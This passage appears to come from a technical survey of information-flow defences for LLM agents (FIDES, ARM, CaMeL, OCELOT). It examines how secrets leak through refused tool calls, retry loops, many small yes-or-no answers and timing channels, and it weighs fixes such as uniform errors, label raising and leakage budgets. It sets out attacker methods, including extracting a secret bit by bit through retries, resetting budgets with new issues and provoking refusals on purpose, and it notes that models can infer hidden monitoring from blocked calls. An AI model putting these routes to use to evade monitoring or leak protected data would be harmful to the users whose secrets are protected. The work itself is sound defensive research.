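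A single refusal usually reveals little, but an attacker could combine many of them to work out what the system protects. An intermediate tool can also change a refusal so that it no longer looks like one. Chinaei cites evidence that recent models can work out from blocked calls alone that a hidden system is monitoring them, so it seems plausible that they could draw other conclusions too.

Refused writes can also reveal information. In the earlier FIDES example, the refusal to post `#translate_0` showed the model that the design document was probably private, although S stayed public. This is less of a problem with a plain session label, because S is usually already private by the time the program refuses a public write.

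#### ARM's link to the next call

ARM records each refused call as a node in its provenance graph (described in the section on intermediate tools) and links it to the next call. A policy can then refuse an outgoing call if tracing the graph back from that call reaches a refusal. In one of Chinaei's three scenarios, this link let ARM stop a leak that the simple baseline allowed.

ARM can't detect whether the refusal influenced the next call, so it treats the call as influenced. Chinaei acknowledges that this will flag harmless calls. For example, if the assistant misspells a file name, is refused, and then thanks somebody for a bug report, ARM would treat the thanks as suspicious. How often this happens in ordinary work is unknown, because the three scenarios contain only attacks.

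The link may also miss leaks. It connects the refusal only to the next call and anything that uses that call's result, but the refusal stays in the context window for the rest of the session, so a model could act on it several calls later. Linking the refusal to every later call would cover these cases but cause many more false alarms.

#### Stopping or carrying on

In the formal version of FIDES, a policy violation ends the run. In the experiments, the agents instead received a message that the program had refused the call, so they could try something else. Costa and colleagues treat this as an advantage, and it is one for ordinary tasks. The Agent Framework also returns an error by default.

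Explicit secrecy probably still holds after this change if the error message contains no secret data, because the definition ignores which actions the agent chooses. But more can leak through those choices. If a run stops at its first refusal, an outsider may learn only that no comment appeared. If the run continues, every step can produce another refusal for the model to act on.

Stopping a run doesn't help much if something else restarts it. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, which runs its label-tracking interpreter inside an ordinary retry loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret. One bit would be tolerable, but CaMeL doesn't track labels in the loop, so an attacker could extract the entire secret bit by bit through repeated attempts. The fix is to track labels in the loop too or to limit the number of attempts. The same applies to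 a user or a scheduled job that restarts an agent after every failure.

#### Uniform refusals and higher labels

Two further repairs seem possible, although the case for them rests on reasoning from the rules above and not on experiments.

The program could return the same error whenever a read fails. An error from `read_file` that says whether a file is missing, protected, too large or damaged reveals up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and always returning "unavailable" would hide which of these is true. The team can keep the real reason in a log that the model can't read. But the assistant would find it harder to correct a misspelled file name, and it could still tell a failed read from a successful one. FlowSeal's checker also gives a uniform answer, but an agent can still guess from a refusal that its text came too close to a protected record.

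Alternatively, the program could treat the refusal as data with its own label and set

S := S ⊔ ℓ(refusal),

where ℓ(refusal) is the label of the facts behind the decision. After a refused read in the contracts folder, S would become private and the assistant could no longer comment publicly. Unlike ARM's link, this covers every later call. But it makes label creep worse, since one mistaken request would be enough to end public comments for the session. An outsider could also plant an issue that provokes a refusal on purpose, just to silence the assistant.

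As a compromise, `read_file` could always return the name of a hidden variable that contains either the file or the error message under a private label. The model couldn't tell which without inspecting the variable, and that would raise S. The assistant might then waste several steps processing an error message, so this probably makes sense only for folders where even the existence of a file is secret. Uniform refusals add little enough overhead to use everywhere.

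### Many small releases

The restricted formats in FIDES limit a yes-or-no answer to 1 bit but don't limit the number of answers. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so if all are equally likely, it contains

log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits.

Thirteen answers can distinguish only 2¹³ = 8,192 values, which isn't quite enough. Fourteen can distinguish 16,384, so they can be enough to identify the code if each one rules out about half of the remaining values. If each answer is chosen from three prepared replies, nine answers can be enough, because 3⁹ = 19,683.

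These figures hold only if someone picks the questions well. Asking whether the code is one particular number reveals about 0.0015 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. But one time in 10,000 the answer is yes, and that one-bit answer reveals the whole code.

#### A budget for each task

Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, propose counting what an agent releases over a whole task. They argue that flow-control systems such as RTBAS decide whether information may leave but not how much of it, and that checks on single messages miss secrets that someone can piece together from several of them. Their program gives each task a fixed budget B and charges every outgoing message against it:

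cost₁ + cost₂ + … + cost_k ≤ B.

The costs are in bits of min-entropy, which depends on how likely the adversary's best guess is to be right. For a secret X,

H∞(X) = −log₂ max Pr[X = x].

The four-digit code has 13.3 bits of uncertainty before anything leaks. If the leakage budget is 5 bits and leakage is counted correctly, the chance that the best guess is right can rise from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2⁵ = 32 in 10,000.

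For each message, a small local model labels the pieces of personal information and proposes a less revealing version, which might give an age range instead of a date of birth. A verifier with no language model checks this proposal, calculates how much it would reveal, and approves the least revealing version that is still useful. It then records the amount revealed in a ledger designed to expose tampering. The verifier counts anything the local model leaves unlabeled at the highest rate. Misleading the local model should therefore cause a refusal or a vaguer message instead of a leak.

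How much of the budget a disclosure uses also depends on how far the user can trust the recipient, and the program treats a recipient it can't verify as an adversary. All recipients draw on the same budget, which matters if they share what they learn. Three services with separate limits of 5 bits could together collect 15 bits, more than the code contains, whereas a shared 5-bit budget would limit them to 5 bits in total.

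Xie and Li prove that the total cost can't exceed the budget, whatever any language model does, because the verifier does the arithmetic. Whether the user's secrets are safe depends on whether the costs are high enough, and the evidence for that comes from experiments. The program never exceeded its budget in 22,585 test runs, but this shows only that the accounting works. The more useful result is that it leaked less and completed more tasks than five other defences on all five benchmarks. It added 18% to the running time.

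It is hard to set how many bits each message should count as, because Xie and Li's privacy goal concerns what the adversary gains in each run, not the average over many runs. In the run where the lucky guess is right, one "yes" reveals 13.3 bits. Counting every yes-or-no answer as 1 bit would be far too low for that run, while counting each as 13.3 bits would rule out many harmless questions. Because the program counts bits for messages, it probably doesn't count what an agent reveals by staying silent.

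For the repository assistant, a budget per task would leave a large gap. Anybody can file another issue, and if each one starts a new task, each gets a fresh budget. The team could instead keep one total for each secret across all tasks. That total would eventually run out, and the assistant then couldn't release anything that depended on the secret. That seems right for a password, but for ordinary code the team would probably have to renew the budget from time to time and accept that the leaks add up.

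### Timing and message size

Some information leaks without appearing in any message or choice of tool. If the assistant takes longer to answer an issue when it finds many matching passages in the private code, the time of its comment reveals something about the code. Someone watching the network may be able to estimate the length of a private document from the size of the encrypted request to `translate`. In the models behind these defences, Costa and colleagues explicitly exclude timing and the length of network packets, and Xie and Li exclude physical side channels.

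In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described covert channels, which are routes that carry information although nobody intended them to. Chinaei uses Lampson's work to distinguish storage channels, which pass information through shared state, from timing channels, which pass it through delays. By this definition, a refusal that influences a later call is a storage channel, with the agent's history as the shared state. ARM can record a refusal as a node in its graph, but a delay leaves nothing comparable to record.

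The usual remedy is to make the assistant's visible behaviour more regular. The team could publish its comments once a day and pad its `translate` requests to a few fixed lengths. A delay of up to a day may be acceptable for bug reports, but it would make the assistant useless for live conversation.
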